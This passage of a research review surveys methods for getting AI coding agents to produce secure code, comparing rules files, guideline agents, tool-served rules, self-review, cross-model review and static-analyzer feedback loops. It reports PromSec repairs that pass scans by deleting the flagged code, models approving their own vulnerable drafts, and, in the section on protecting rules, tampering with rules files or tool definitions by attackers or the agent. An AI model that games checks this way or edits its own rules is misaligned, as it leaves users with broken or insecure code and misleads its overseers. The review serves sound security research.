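Under this arrangement, a good rule can fail because the agent never saw it, especially in long tasks, where agents often leave the documents unread. Guo and colleagues treat this as a separate fault. They record which documents the agent opened and whether it opened them before its first edit. If it missed the right one, they rewrite the index entry, move the rule to another document or group related documents together, because rewording a rule the agent hasn't read wouldn't help. One such change to Claude Code's library also cut the model's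 input per task by 14%.

Skills work similarly. A skill is a package of instructions and resources for a particular kind of work, and the model decides from the task whether to use it. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares skills with an 8 KB documentation index placed in AGENTS.md, using questions about new functions in Next.js, the company's web framework. The index led to a pass rate of 100%. Skills reached at most 79%, even when the instructions explicitly told the agent to use them. Without those instructions, skills did no better than no documentation at all. The main reason is probably that the agent never invoked the skill in 56% of cases, a figure quoted by a reader in a Cursor forum thread of the same title.

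This was a company's test of its own framework, and it didn't concern security. Security is likely to be a harder case. An agent that misuses an unfamiliar function will often get an error message, which gives it a reason to look for documentation, but if it pastes a username into a query, it still gets the right record back, and nothing prompts it to open the document on SQL injection. It seems safer to keep at least a short list of dangerous situations in the file that every session loads, and to leave only the details for later.

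### SCGAgent: one guideline at a time

Saul, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SCGAgent*, took the decision of when to consult the rules away from the model. An ordinary program controls the order of work and calls the model for each step:

1. The model writes a draft of the code and a set of unit tests, which are small functional tests, from the task description.
2. The program runs the tests. If any fail, the model judges whether the task really requires the code to pass them. If so, the model revises the code; otherwise it writes new tests. After three rounds the program continues with whatever code it has.
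3. The model lists the CWE types that might be present in the draft.
4. The program looks up the guidelines that experts have written for those types.
5. For each guideline in turn, the model judges whether it is relevant. If it is, the model makes the smallest change that follows it.
6. After every such change, the program repeats step 2 before it moves on to the next guideline.

The guidelines are mostly concrete. One bans the C function `atoi`, which converts text to a number but cannot report an error, and names `strtol` as its replacement. Another bans functions that start a command shell.

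Saul and colleagues traced a case that shows why the tests matter. The task was to build a web address by adding a user ID to the address of a service. The draft checked only that the ID was not empty, so an attacker could choose an ID that altered the destination. The guideline for this danger was one of the vaguer ones, requiring the code to treat all input as malicious and reject anything invalid. In response, the model allowed only letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. This rejected some legitimate IDs and failed the unit tests, so the model then also allowed periods, tildes and the @ sign.

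Saul and colleagues count the final version as both working and secure. But the new check, as printed, seems to accept an ID of two periods, which web software commonly treats as an instruction to go up one level in the address. The tests helped the model correct an overly strict rule, but only for the inputs they included.

The main experiment used the 31 CWEval tasks in C, with five attempts at each. In the table, P is again the rate of working code, and J is the rate of code that is both working and secure.

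| Model | Task only, P / J (%) | With a one-sentence reminder, P / J (%) | With SCGAgent, P / J (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 87.1 / 60.6 | 87.1 / 61.9 | 85.2 / 75.5 |
| o1 | 89.0 / 60.6 | 83.9 / 65.2 | 85.8 / 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 87.1 / 57.4 | 86.5 / 63.9 | 75.5 / 56.1 |
| o4-mini | 89.0 / 67.1 | 88.4 / 74.8 | 74.8 / 69.7 |

Sonnet 3.7 gained almost 15 points in J and lost only two in P. With o1, SCGAgent did about as well as the reminder, and with GPT-4o and o4-mini it did worse. The secure share is misleading for o4-mini. SCGAgent made 93% of that model's working code secure, the highest share of any model, but the one-sentence reminder would have given a user more programs that both worked and were secure.

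Saul and colleagues attribute the difference to the unit tests. GPT-4o's final tests let broken code through in 13% of attempts and o4-mini's in 10%, compared with 5% for Sonnet 3.7 and 6% for o1. This fits the pattern in the table, though four models is a small sample.

Removing parts of the procedure with Sonnet 3.7 showed which ones mattered. Descriptions of the likely CWE types, without guidelines, left J at 59.1%, no better than with no advice. Guidelines without tests raised J to 69.9% but lowered P to 80.6%. When the model had to revise its code until it passed the tests, and could not replace a bad test, J dropped back to 63.4% and P to 72.0%. Some of the tests used the wrong file path or checked for requirements that weren't in the task, and the model damaged good code to pass them. Letting the model replace faulty tests produced the final result.

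The CWE descriptions failed, which is consistent with the six-level experiment by Guo and colleagues, where general advice had no clear effect. Naming a danger seems to help little without also telling the model what to write instead.

Choosing the right guidelines remained a weak point. Sonnet 3.7 listed about three CWE types per draft, but the list included the type the task was designed around only 44.8% of the time. When Saul and colleagues supplied the correct type, J rose to 81.7%. Adding the benchmark's own functional tests brought it to 84.9%, but nobody would have those tests in ordinary use.

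### Why supplying the whole list worked poorly

Saul and colleagues first tried putting every guideline into the prompt. They report that code quality dropped dramatically because the model struggled to identify which guidelines applied, but they give no figures. A likely reason is that a model can apply an instruction such as "reject any input that is not valid" to many functions, including some where it would do harm. If the model tries to follow dozens of such instructions at once, it adds checks that the task does not need, and each may reject valid input.

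Guo and colleagues saw no such collapse when they supplied all 218 OWASP principles. The two results could both hold if a model can ignore a vague principle but acts on a concrete instruction, though neither study tested this. The studies also used different models and tasks.

SCGAgent selected relevant guidelines and applied them one at a time. Saul and colleagues do not measure the effects of these two changes separately, so it is unclear whether supplying a short list of relevant guidelines all at once would have worked nearly as well. This matters for cost, because a single guideline can take eight model calls: one to check its relevance, one to change the code, and two for each of up to three failed test runs.

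### Cisco's trial with rules served as tools

Cisco tested a lighter arrangement in which the model looks up rules itself. According to Bartlett, the company made 22 Project CodeGuard rules available through a server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. When the model classified a task as involving passwords, database queries or another risky subject, it could call a tool to get the relevant rule.

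Two simple agents, both running GPT-5, answered the same 2,717 prompts. One had no tools, while the other had the rules and was instructed to check for relevant "coding guideline tools" before writing code. Bartlett avoided the word "security" in those instructions because the word alone might have made the agent more careful. Semgrep then scanned all 5,434 answers, and CodeQL scanned those it was suited to. Both are static analyzers, programs that look for weaknesses in source code without running it. Every issue they reported, except the least severe, counted as an alert.

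| Benchmark | Prompts | Alerts without rules | Alerts with rules | Reduction (%) | Answers with no alert (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own prompts, based on OWASP topics | 680 | 107 | 65 | 39.3 | 88.8 → 92.2 |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 66 | 27 | 59.1 | 68.6 → 85.1 |
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | 28.9 | 91.2 → 93.1 |
| All three | 2,717 | 415 | 264 | 36.4 | |

The reduction was statistically significant on each benchmark. It was largest on SecurityEval, an academic benchmark, rather than on Cisco's own prompts, which Cisco had matched to the topics of the rules. The rules evidently helped beyond the cases that Cisco had designed for them.

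The 36% figure makes the change look larger than most users would notice, because about nine in ten answers had no alert to begin with. Based on the last column, roughly 280 of the 2,717 answers had at least one alert before the change, and 200 did after. That is a worthwhile improvement for little effort, but it affected about three answers in a hundred.

The trial's design leaves the cause of the improvement uncertain. Only one agent was told to consult guidelines, and that instruction might have encouraged more careful code whatever the guidelines contained. A one-sentence request can achieve a lot by itself, as it did with GPT-5.6-Sol, so the trial needed a third agent with a plain security reminder to show how much the rules themselves added. Bartlett reports that the chosen wording made the model call the tools reliably, but gives no rate. Cisco also didn't try the same 22 rules in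 a rules file, so the trial doesn't show that tools are a better way to deliver them.

Bartlett acknowledges further limits. The trial covered one model, most answers were single-file snippets, and the two agents were much simpler than Claude Code or Cursor. No security expert read the answers. Alert counts overstate security because analyzers miss weaknesses that match none of their patterns. Above all, Bartlett reports no functional tests, so some of the improvement could have come from code that no longer worked. Cisco was also testing its own product.

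### Whether the safer code still does the job

Bartlett's main example shows how hard this is to judge from the code alone. It uses a SecurityEval prompt for code that takes data from a web request, decodes it from base64 (a way of writing any data as plain characters), deserializes it and returns the result. Deserializing data means rebuilding a program's objects from their stored form.

The agent without rules used pickle, Python's format for storing objects. Loading pickled data can run commands chosen by whoever created it, so this code would let a visitor take over the server. The agent with rules used JSON, a text format that holds only simple values such as numbers, text and lists. It also added a check for empty requests.

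The prompt doesn't name a format, so JSON is a legitimate choice. In a real project, however, the programs that send the data usually already use a set format. If they send pickled objects, code that expects JSON will fail on every request. If they can switch to JSON, they will still need extra code for types it can't represent, such as dates or sets.

Two smaller changes could also cause trouble. The new code returns a finished web response instead of the deserialized data specified in the prompt, so another function in the program could not use the result in the same way. It also decodes base64 strictly and so rejects data that contains line breaks, which some encoding programs insert. Rejecting such data would repeat the O'Brien mistake where few reviewers would look for it.

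Replacing pickle was still the right choice for untrusted data. If existing programs depend on pickle, the code that writes the data and the code that reads it both have to change, and an agent that changes only one should at least report it. A functional test that sent a stored object and compared the result with the original would have revealed any mismatch.

### Protecting the rules themselves

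Whoever can edit a rules file can influence all the code the agent writes afterwards. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* therefore advises teams to treat these files as security-critical configuration. A malicious pull request or the agent itself could change them. OWASP recommends that a person approve every change, that automatic checks flag any pull request that changes a rules file, and that teams search their existing files for instructions that weaken security.

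Claude Code can also keep notes for itself based on a developer's corrections. These notes carry over to later sessions much as a rules file does, so it makes sense for developers to read them too.

Rules served as tools need similar protection. A server's owner, or someone who has broken into the server, can change a tool after a team has approved it. OWASP suggests recording the approved tool definitions and comparing them with the current ones. A shared server makes it easy to correct a rule for many projects at once, but a harmful change would spread just as quickly.

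Many problems in rules files are probably accidents. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* found contradictory instructions, links to private resources and values that might be secrets, which together made up about 1.5% of the instructions it classified. A rules file is an especially bad place for a password, because the coding tool may send the file's contents to the model's provider in every session.

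It is not yet clear how much a tampered file affects the code. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) measured changes in the share of secure code ranging from an 8-point drop to a 6-point rise, but they made only one attempt per task and could not rule out a real effect. They recommend reviewing rules files as carefully as code. That review has to include deletions, because a pull request that removes the line on parameterized queries leaves nothing suspicious in the file, but the next agent to write a username lookup won't have the rule.

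## Asking the agent to review its own code

A security rule has to anticipate a mistake before the agent makes it. A review starts from a finished draft, so the reviewer can ask what an attacker could do with this particular code. In self-review, the model that wrote the code also criticises it. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The model writes the code.
2. It receives a request to look for weaknesses in that code.
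3. It revises the code to fix whatever it found.
4. The loop repeats until the model finds nothing more or reaches a set number of rounds.

In the username lookup example, the model might write the injectable query first, notice the danger in step 2 and fix it in step 3. Nobody tells it about SQL injection between steps, so the loop works only if the model can recognise a weakness in its draft that it failed to avoid while writing.

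The model can review its code in the same conversation, with its earlier reasoning still in context, including whatever led to the flaw. It can also review the code in a fresh context, where it sees only the code and perhaps the task. Or a different model can do the review, which also brings different training.

### Recognising a weakness after writing it

Morkonda and colleagues argue that models can identify vulnerabilities in code they have just produced, and ask why they don't do so before returning it. They gave 81 Python prompts to seven tools, including GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude 3. The prompts described ordinary features whose code often contains one of twelve common weaknesses. The 567 resulting programs contained 995 vulnerabilities, and 73% to 90% of each tool's programs had at least one. In some cases, the model had added a comment warning that its code was highly insecure for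 real use.

Part of Morkonda and colleagues' method comes close to a self-review experiment. CodeQL found no instances of six of the twelve weaknesses, so they asked GPT-4o to look for those six in every program, including those it had written. By their counts, GPT-4o reported 60 instances in its own code and between 53 and 69 in the code from each of the other tools. These counts show no sign that it was lenient towards its own work, although nobody knows how many flaws each set of programs contained.

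GPT-4o may also have been too strict as a reviewer. Some of the 51 SQL injection findings seem to concern parameterized queries, which are the standard fix for SQL injection. Morkonda and colleagues fault these queries for lacking further input checks.

Blain and Noiseux (2026) ran a more direct test in *Broken by Default*. They used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to prove that certain programs were vulnerable. In a typical case, a C program reserves memory for `n` numbers by multiplying `n` by the size of each number. If `n` is large enough, the product is too big to store in 32 bits and wraps round to a small value, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. Z3 finds a value of `n` for which this happens.

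Blain and Noiseux gave 89 vulnerable programs back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 of them as vulnerable (79%), with results ranging from 12 of 18 for GPT-4o to 17 of 17 for Mistral Large. On the same set of prompts, telling the models to follow security best practices when writing the code had only reduced the share of vulnerable programs from 64.8% to 60.8%. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that a model can recognise many flaws that a general instruction doesn't stop it from writing.

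The 79% calls for some caution. Blain and Noiseux founded the company whose analysis tool they used. Every program in the review was vulnerable, so a model that flagged everything would have scored 100%, which may be how Mistral Large got its perfect score. The experiment also tested only whether the models recognized the vulnerabilities, not whether they could fix them without breaking the code.

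*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) also supports the idea that models make capable reviewers. It points to their growing success at finding unknown flaws in human-written code, including code that experts had already examined, and predicts the same for generated code. Users without security training may have no better reviewer available. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) recreated their situation by having Claude Code review nine scripts written by three models. It recorded Claude Code's findings, at most five per script, without correcting them, so it doesn't show how many flaws such a user would miss.

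### A review that approved the flaw

*SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that missed a flaw when reviewing its own code, although it had already written down the rule that the code broke. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a reasoning model that writes out a long train of thought before its answer, had to write code that builds a web address from a user-supplied prefix and a trusted domain. Early in its reasoning, the model wrote that `#` and `?` would make a prefix invalid, but its draft rejected only empty prefixes and those containing slashes. The model reread the draft, concluded that the checks were sufficient and delivered the code unchanged.

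Suppose the trusted domain is example.com and an attacker supplies the prefix `evil.com#`. The result is:

`https://evil.com#.example.com`

Everything after the `#` refers to a place within a page, so the request goes to evil.com. The model's review seems to have covered the cases the draft already handled, and rereading the code did not reveal which characters were missing.

Han and colleagues looked for the same pattern in six open reasoning models on 173 tasks. Of the working programs, 13% to 36% were insecure on CWEval and 43% to 61% on SecCodeBench, a second security benchmark. When the reasoning mentioned security, 5% to 61% of the runs still ended in insecure code, depending on the model and benchmark. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the reasoning mentioned security at least as often for secure programs as for insecure ones, so a mention is a good sign but doesn't guarantee secure code. The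 researchers identified mentions only by matching parts of words such as "secure" and "vulnerability", so they couldn't distinguish a careful review from a passing remark.

A long stretch of reasoning after drafting code evidently doesn't ensure a good check. On CWEval, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote an average of about 6,000 more tokens (words or parts of words) after finishing the draft closest to its final code, and 20.5% of its working programs were insecure. GLM-5.3-Flash averaged only 217 more tokens, but 13.2% of its working programs were insecure. The two models also differ in many other ways.

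### The same error in someone else's words

A model might fail to correct an error because it can't recognise it, or because the error is in its own output. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or in a partial reply that the model then continued as its own. For example, a model might correct a user who claims that 1 + 1 is 3, but not correct the same claim in its own answer.

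Let A(own) be the share of cases in which the model reaches the right answer despite an error in its own reply, and A(user) the share when the same error comes from the user. Tsui defines the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − A(own) / A(user)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. The tasks ranged from trivial questions to multi-step math problems.

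Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, so the models were often able to correct themselves but didn't. Tsui traces this to training examples that are mostly polished answers and rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. Further training on 5,306 examples of reasoning, many of which contained corrections, reduced one small model's blind spot by 76%.

Reasoning models are trained on many such corrections, and their blind spot was small or negative. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of the errors placed in its own replies, compared with 4.5% with reasoning turned off. The 64.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about today's coding agents, which mostly run reasoning models.

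Those models can still approve insecure code, as Qwen3.6 did. A model that rechecks a wrong sum can notice that it conflicts with the question. The web address check worked for all the prefixes covered in the draft but was vulnerable in a case the draft left out. Tsui's tasks contained no code, so good self-correction in mathematics may not carry over to security.

Tsui also tested errors that the models had made themselves and left uncorrected. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors when they were presented as someone else's. That is much lower than the 79% that Blain and Noiseux reported, perhaps because a model that gets a sum wrong has already tried to get it right. A security review can cover problems that the model didn't consider when it wrote the code. A fresh context may help less than explicitly asking the model to look for attacks, though neither study compared the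 two.

### Reflection-Driven Control and its memory of repairs

If rereading the code doesn't give the model enough information, the review can add material from outside. *Reflection-Driven Control for Trustworthy Code Agents* (Wang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adds examples of earlier repairs. The model first does a quick security check, answering with one word, SAFE or UNSAFE. If the answer is SAFE, the code skips the rest of the review.

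If the answer is UNSAFE, the system can draw on two memories. A dynamic memory holds repairs from earlier tasks, and a static memory holds secure coding standards and information on known vulnerabilities. The system scores how closely each stored case resembles the current code, with a maximum score of 1. If the dynamic memory yields enough cases and the best one scores at least 0.70, the system uses only that memory. Otherwise it searches both.

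The system then puts the retrieved repairs and guidelines into a new prompt, which instructs the model to identify the weakness, plan a repair and then write the new version. For the username lookup, the prompt might include another query before and after its repair. The system filters the new code, checks that it compiles, and adds verified repairs to the dynamic memory for later tasks.

The weak point is the model's first answer. If the model misses a flaw and labels the code SAFE, the system retrieves nothing that could have revealed the mistake. It also stores the flawed code in its memory as a safe case.

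Wang, Quan and colleagues tested the system on short C and Python tasks covering eight classes of weakness: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in a visitor's browser), path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folder), integer overflow and four kinds of memory error. They compared the same agent with and without the reflection system.

| Model | Compiled code with no CodeQL finding (%) | Reported pass rate (%) |
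|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93.7 → 96.6 | 88.0 → 92.4 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 → 95.0 | 95.2 → 94.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 83.7 → 94.9 | 86.7 → 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 → 97.1 | 91.4 → 94.9 |

The security gains are consistent, but the effect on working code is hard to judge. Wang, Quan and colleagues define the pass rate as the share of compiled programs that produce the right output, but the rates they report nearly match the share of all programs that compiled, so they may show only that the code compiled. For GPT-3.5 Turbo without reflection, 22.0 out of 25 programs compiled, or 88.0%. Another count also conflicts with its definition, because it lists an average of 23.4 programs from the same model that both compiled and passed the security check, more than the 22.0 that compiled. J cannot be calculated reliably from these numbers.

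The memory also had an unusual advantage because the experiment repeated the same tasks in five runs, so from the second run onwards it could contain a repair for the task at hand. The average similarity of the retrieved cases rose from 0.85 to 0.98, but the rate of successful security repairs varied between 84% and 92% with no steady improvement. Repairs succeeded every time with retrieved cases that had a similarity of at least 0.95 and 75% of the time with cases below 0.70, though only eight retrieved cases were in the lower group. It remains uncertain how much the memory would help with unfamiliar code. According to Wang, Quan and colleagues, a single round of reflection brought most of the benefit, which is an argument for keeping the loop short.

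### Naming the risks before writing

The agent can also think about security risks before it writes any code. Zhao and colleagues tested this on the 186 SusVibes tasks with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet, using three sets of instructions. All three included the general reminder to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. The second set also listed all the CWE types in the benchmark and told the agent to choose the most relevant ones, save its choice and guard against them. The third named the task's true CWE type, which an ordinary user wouldn't know.

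| Instructions | P (%) | J (%) | J/P (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0 | 11.8 | 21 |
| Reminder, and the agent names likely CWEs | 50.0 | 14.5 | 29 |
| Reminder, and the true CWE supplied | 55.4 | 15.1 | 27 |

When the agent named the risks itself, J rose by 2.7 points and P fell by 7. That means five more solutions were both working and secure, but 13 fewer worked at all. Giving the agent the true CWE led to six more solutions that were both working and secure, and only three fewer that worked at all. The loss of about seven points that Zhao and colleagues emphasise therefore applies only when the agent names the risks itself. The gains of five or six tasks could be partly due to chance. Every run included the general reminder, so the trial can't show whether the reminder helped.

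The CWE types the agent chose help explain the loss. It named an average of 7.2 per task, although a task had only about 1.1, and roughly nine in ten were wrong. Each wrong name can lead to an unnecessary check, as an overlong list of guidelines can. Zhao and colleagues found that under these instructions insecure solutions more often became secure, but working, secure solutions also more often stopped working. They suspect that an agent focusing on security can neglect functional requirements and unusual cases.

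Even with seven guesses, the agent often missed the real risk. Its guesses covered 67% of the true risk types for solutions that worked and were secure, and 56% for solutions that worked but were vulnerable. Naming the right risk seems to help, but the agent still wrote many vulnerable programs after naming it.

An agent that correctly names a vulnerability may still choose the wrong fix. In one SusVibes task, an agent had to write the part of Wagtail that turns an editor's links into HTML. Its code copied external addresses into the page unchanged, so a malicious editor could store an address beginning with `javascript:`, which runs a script in the browser of anyone who clicks the link. The original fix accepts only approved kinds of address. An agent told only to avoid cross-site scripting might instead reject every address that doesn't begin with `https:`, which would stop the attack but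 break links to email addresses.

### How much a second model adds

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, but acknowledges that a model may overlook the same kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. It also warns that a model may silently approve a change that a human reviewer would have questioned. Its main remedy is to use several reviewers, possibly based on different models, and accept the code only when they agree.

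A second reviewer helps less if it misses the same flaws as the first. In the experiment by Blain and Noiseux, the models missed 19 of 89 vulnerable programs, or 21%. Two reviewers with that miss rate would both miss fewer than 5% of vulnerable programs if their mistakes were unrelated, but 21% if they always missed the same ones. *The End of Code Review* does not measure where real pairs of models fall between these limits.

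Zhao and colleagues found that Kimi K2 was better at avoiding cryptographic weaknesses, while Gemini 3 Pro did better on access control. If models differ in the same way when reviewing code, they could catch some of the flaws that others miss. Even models that make the same mistake when writing code may recognise it in review. All seven models in the main study by Blain and Noiseux wrote C code without the necessary overflow check, yet the models in the review experiment recognised most of the proven flaws.

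Changing the reviewer probably won't fix other gaps. A model from another company would still have no information about a project's unwritten policies, such as who may see which records. Giving the reviewer the relevant rule is likely to help more here than changing the model.

More reviewers also raise more false alarms. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly object to 20% of sound programs, independently of each other. If both must approve, they will hold up 36% of sound programs.

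UT Austin's *Models should verify each other*, a set of course slides, describes a procedure to address this problem but reports no measurements. A different model reviews the change in a fresh context, with a record of the change and read-only access to the project. It does not receive the coding agent's explanation, which could lead it to the same mistaken conclusion. It needs access to the project because a reviewer who sees only the changed lines can't tell which permission checks already exist elsewhere.

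The writer must answer every finding but doesn't have to accept it. In the slides' example, the writer has fixed a cache that leaked one customer's data to another. The reviewer objects that no test covers two customers with the same user number. The writer points to an existing test that covers this case and fails on the old code, and the reviewer checks this in the next round. If the writer couldn't object, it might add whatever protection the reviewer asked for, even if it wasn't needed.

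The number of rounds is limited. If a serious objection remains after the last round, a person decides, because reaching the limit doesn't count as approval. Wherever possible, the two models settle disagreements by reproducing the failure, for example by running the injection attack on the username lookup.

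## Static analyzers that interrupt or correct the agent

A static analyzer such as Semgrep or CodeQL applies the same rules to every draft. A model may judge the same code differently from one day to the next, and two models reviewing it can miss the same flaw. Analyzers are also fast and inexpensive to run, and each alert includes a rule and a line of code, so a program can easily pass it to a model.

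### How Semgrep, Bandit and CodeQL find weaknesses

Bandit works only on Python. It parses a program into a tree that records what each piece of code is, such as an import, a function call or a string, and runs a set of small checks on that tree. In the username lookup, one check would find where the program assembles what looks like a database query from parts. Semgrep covers many languages and works in a similar way, with rules written as patterns that resemble the code they match.

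CodeQL stores the program in a database and follows data from one function to another, so it can check whether text from a web request reaches the query. A simple pattern rule flags every assembled query, but CodeQL can skip those whose parts all come from the program itself. However, CodeQL depends on lists of the places where untrusted data enters a program and where it can do harm, and it misses the flaw if a list is incomplete.

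None of these methods works well when the flaw is a missing check. Consider a function in a web shop:

```python
def show_invoice(invoice_id):
    return db.get_invoice(invoice_id)
```

If any customer can call this function, they can read somebody else's invoice by changing the number in the web address. But the same two lines would be correct in a tool for accountants who may see every invoice. An analyzer has no pattern to match unless it is given the rules for who may see what. OWASP's *Source Code Analysis Tools* lists SQL injection and buffer overflows among the flaws that analyzers find well, and access control, authentication and configuration among those they find poorly. Agents did worst on flaws that depend on a policy, which are also among those that analyzers are weakest at finding.

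Even on the flaws they cover, analyzers are often wrong about individual programs. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared Semgrep and CodeQL with human judgments of 1,080 samples of model-written code. Semgrep classified 60% of the samples as secure, close to the 61% that humans judged secure, but its results matched the human judgments on only 65% of the samples. CodeQL's results matched on 61%, the same rate a tool would get by classifying every sample as secure.

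In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) also checked a small sample by hand. Of 21 vulnerable programs, CodeQL missed 19, Bandit missed 18, and Bearer, another analyzer, missed 12. Two language models used as reviewers instead flagged secure programs as vulnerable. One of them, Llama 3.3, found every vulnerable program only because it flagged every program.

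Whether an analyzer has missed a vulnerability can be debatable. Dai and colleagues fault CodeQL for not flagging a program that runs a shell script supplied by the user. But the task was to run that script, so it is hard to see how a model could remove the danger and still complete the task.

### FDSP and the choice of a repair

The simplest way to use an analyzer is to let the model finish its code, scan it and return the report. Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, extended this into a loop called Feedback-Driven Security Patching, or FDSP:

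1. The model writes the code.
2. Bandit scans it.
3. If Bandit raises an alert, the model reads the report and proposes several possible repairs.
4. The model tries each proposal, more than once if necessary, until Bandit raises no alert or the attempts run out.

In one example, GPT-4 wrote a function that counts the rows in a database table and pasted the table's name into the query. After receiving Bandit's alert, it proposed a parameterized query, a list of permitted table names, or a library that builds queries safely. The parameterized query can't work here because a placeholder can't stand for a table or column name. Having several proposals gives the model alternatives when one can't work. On 470 prompts based on Stack Overflow questions, Bandit still flagged 10.0% of GPT-4's programs when the model made one proposal and 7.4% when it made several.

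The list of permitted names would stop the attack, but the program would still build the query from text, so Bandit would probably flag it again. FDSP would then count a sound repair as a failure. This may be one reason GPT-4 left 80% of its SQL injection alerts unresolved.

How well FDSP works also depends on which analyzer does the scoring. On another set of 150 prompts, Bandit flagged 38.2% of GPT-4's first drafts and 6.0% of the programs that FDSP had repaired. Asking GPT-4 to find and fix any security issue, without giving it a report, left 35.3% flagged. When CodeQL scored the same programs, it flagged 4.7% after the simple request and 6.7% after FDSP, a difference of only three programs.

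Alrashedy and colleagues didn't test whether the repaired programs still worked. They acknowledge that repairs might break a program and explain that tests were hard to write because the code depended on databases and operating systems.

### PromSec and the deleted code

*PromSec* (Nazzal and Khreishah, 2024) changes the prompt instead of giving the model a report. Bandit counts the types of weakness in the model's code. If it finds any, PromSec converts the code into a graph of the order in which its parts can run. A separately trained neural network alters the graph to reduce the weaknesses, and PromSec turns the graph back into code. The language model then writes a prompt that could have produced this code and uses that prompt to generate the next version. The loop repeats until Bandit finds nothing or the loop reaches its limit, which was 20 rounds in the main experiments.

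The method looks for the prompt p that minimises

α · k(c) + β · d(c, c₀)

Here c is the code that the prompt produces, c₀ is the original code, k(c) is the number of weaknesses that Bandit reports, and d(c, c₀) measures how far the new code's behaviour departs from the original. The weights α and β set the balance between the two goals. An empty function has a k of zero, so only d penalizes it. But PromSec estimates d mainly from the similarity of the two graphs, without running the code. Nazzal and Khreishah separately compared the outputs of 20 specially designed programs before and after repair, and all 20 behaved as before.

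Dai and colleagues tested PromSec on a much larger set of 1,140 Python tasks with functional tests. With GPT-3.5, the model Nazzal and Khreishah had mainly used, the share of programs that worked fell from 50.8% to 31.7%. The share that worked and raised no alert from any of three analyzers fell from 32.2% to 24.5%. With another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, they examined 63 programs that worked but were insecure before PromSec, and were "secure" but broken afterward. In 58 of them, PromSec's version was missing the code that had caused the alert.

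### Interrupting the model at the flagged line

FDSP and PromSec start repairs after the model has finished a draft, and pass the alert through several intermediate steps. That takes many model calls and makes it hard to tell how much the alert itself contributed. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) instead interrupts the model while it is writing. A control program runs Semgrep after every completed line if the code so far is valid Python. If Semgrep raises an alert, the program stops the model, deletes the flagged code, adds the warning to the model's context and lets it continue. The paper tests two ways of adding the warning, called Comment and Steering.

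Comment puts the warning into the code. The model has instructions to announce each block of code with a short comment, and these comments serve as points to return to. Suppose the model imports Python's standard XML parser, which is unsafe for files from strangers. The control program goes back to the last announcement before the import and adds a line below it, after which the model might continue like this (with Semgrep's message shortened):

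```python
# We will now import the XML parser.
# I will avoid this issue: the standard XML parser is unsafe.
import defusedxml.ElementTree as ET
```

In steering, the control program removes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds a warning to the end of the user's message. The warning contains the rule's name, its CWE type, Semgrep's message and a recommended repair. GPT-5.2 wrote one recommended repair for each Python rule in advance. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

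If the same alert returns immediately, Steering deletes all the code and starts again. A model that has imported a package tends to use it, so deleting only a later line may not be enough. Steering interrupts the model at most five times per program and shows it at most two alerts at a time. If an alert remains after the fifth interruption, the model finishes the program with the analyzer switched off.

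### Three benchmarks with different kinds of alert

Lunghi and colleagues chose three sets of Python tasks that differ in how well alerts from Semgrep and Bandit match real weaknesses and the task's requirements.

| Benchmark | Tasks used | How the study decided whether code was secure | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 73 | A language model, GPT-5.1, judged the code | Common by design |
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | Rare |
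| BaxBench | 84 | Attacks on the running server | The most common one contradicts the task |

RiskyPy includes only tasks that a small model could solve and for which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution, so it is the most favourable setting for this kind of help. In *Toward Secure Code Generation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2024) built SecEvalPlus, which has separate functional and security tests for each task. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks, each requiring the server side of a web application, and the study used the Python tasks that need only a single file.

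In every case, security was measured with something other than the analyzer that guided the agent. GPT-5.1, the judge on RiskyPy, is the least certain of these measures. Two experts labelled 50 programs to check it, but they agreed on only 33 (66%), with one calling 30 programs secure and the other 17. GPT-5.1 agreed with each expert more often, on about 73% of the programs. It is a reasonable substitute for an expert, but a stricter expert would have given lower scores throughout.

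### What the interruptions achieved

The table gives P and J (the working-and-secure rate) on RiskyPy. Self-Refine, the self-review loop from the previous section, uses no analyzer, so its results show how much a model can gain from revision alone.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, P / J (%) | Qwen2.5-72B, P / J (%) | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, P / J (%) | Tokens written by DeepSeek, relative to no guidance |
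|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 72.6 / 31.5 | 82.6 / 34.7 | 96.3 / 52.5 | 1.0 |
| Self-Refine | 71.2 / 31.5 | 58.0 / 25.6 | 89.5 / 63.5 | 18.3 |
| FDSP | 52.1 / 27.4 | 52.1 / 30.6 | 77.6 / 66.2 | 9.8 |
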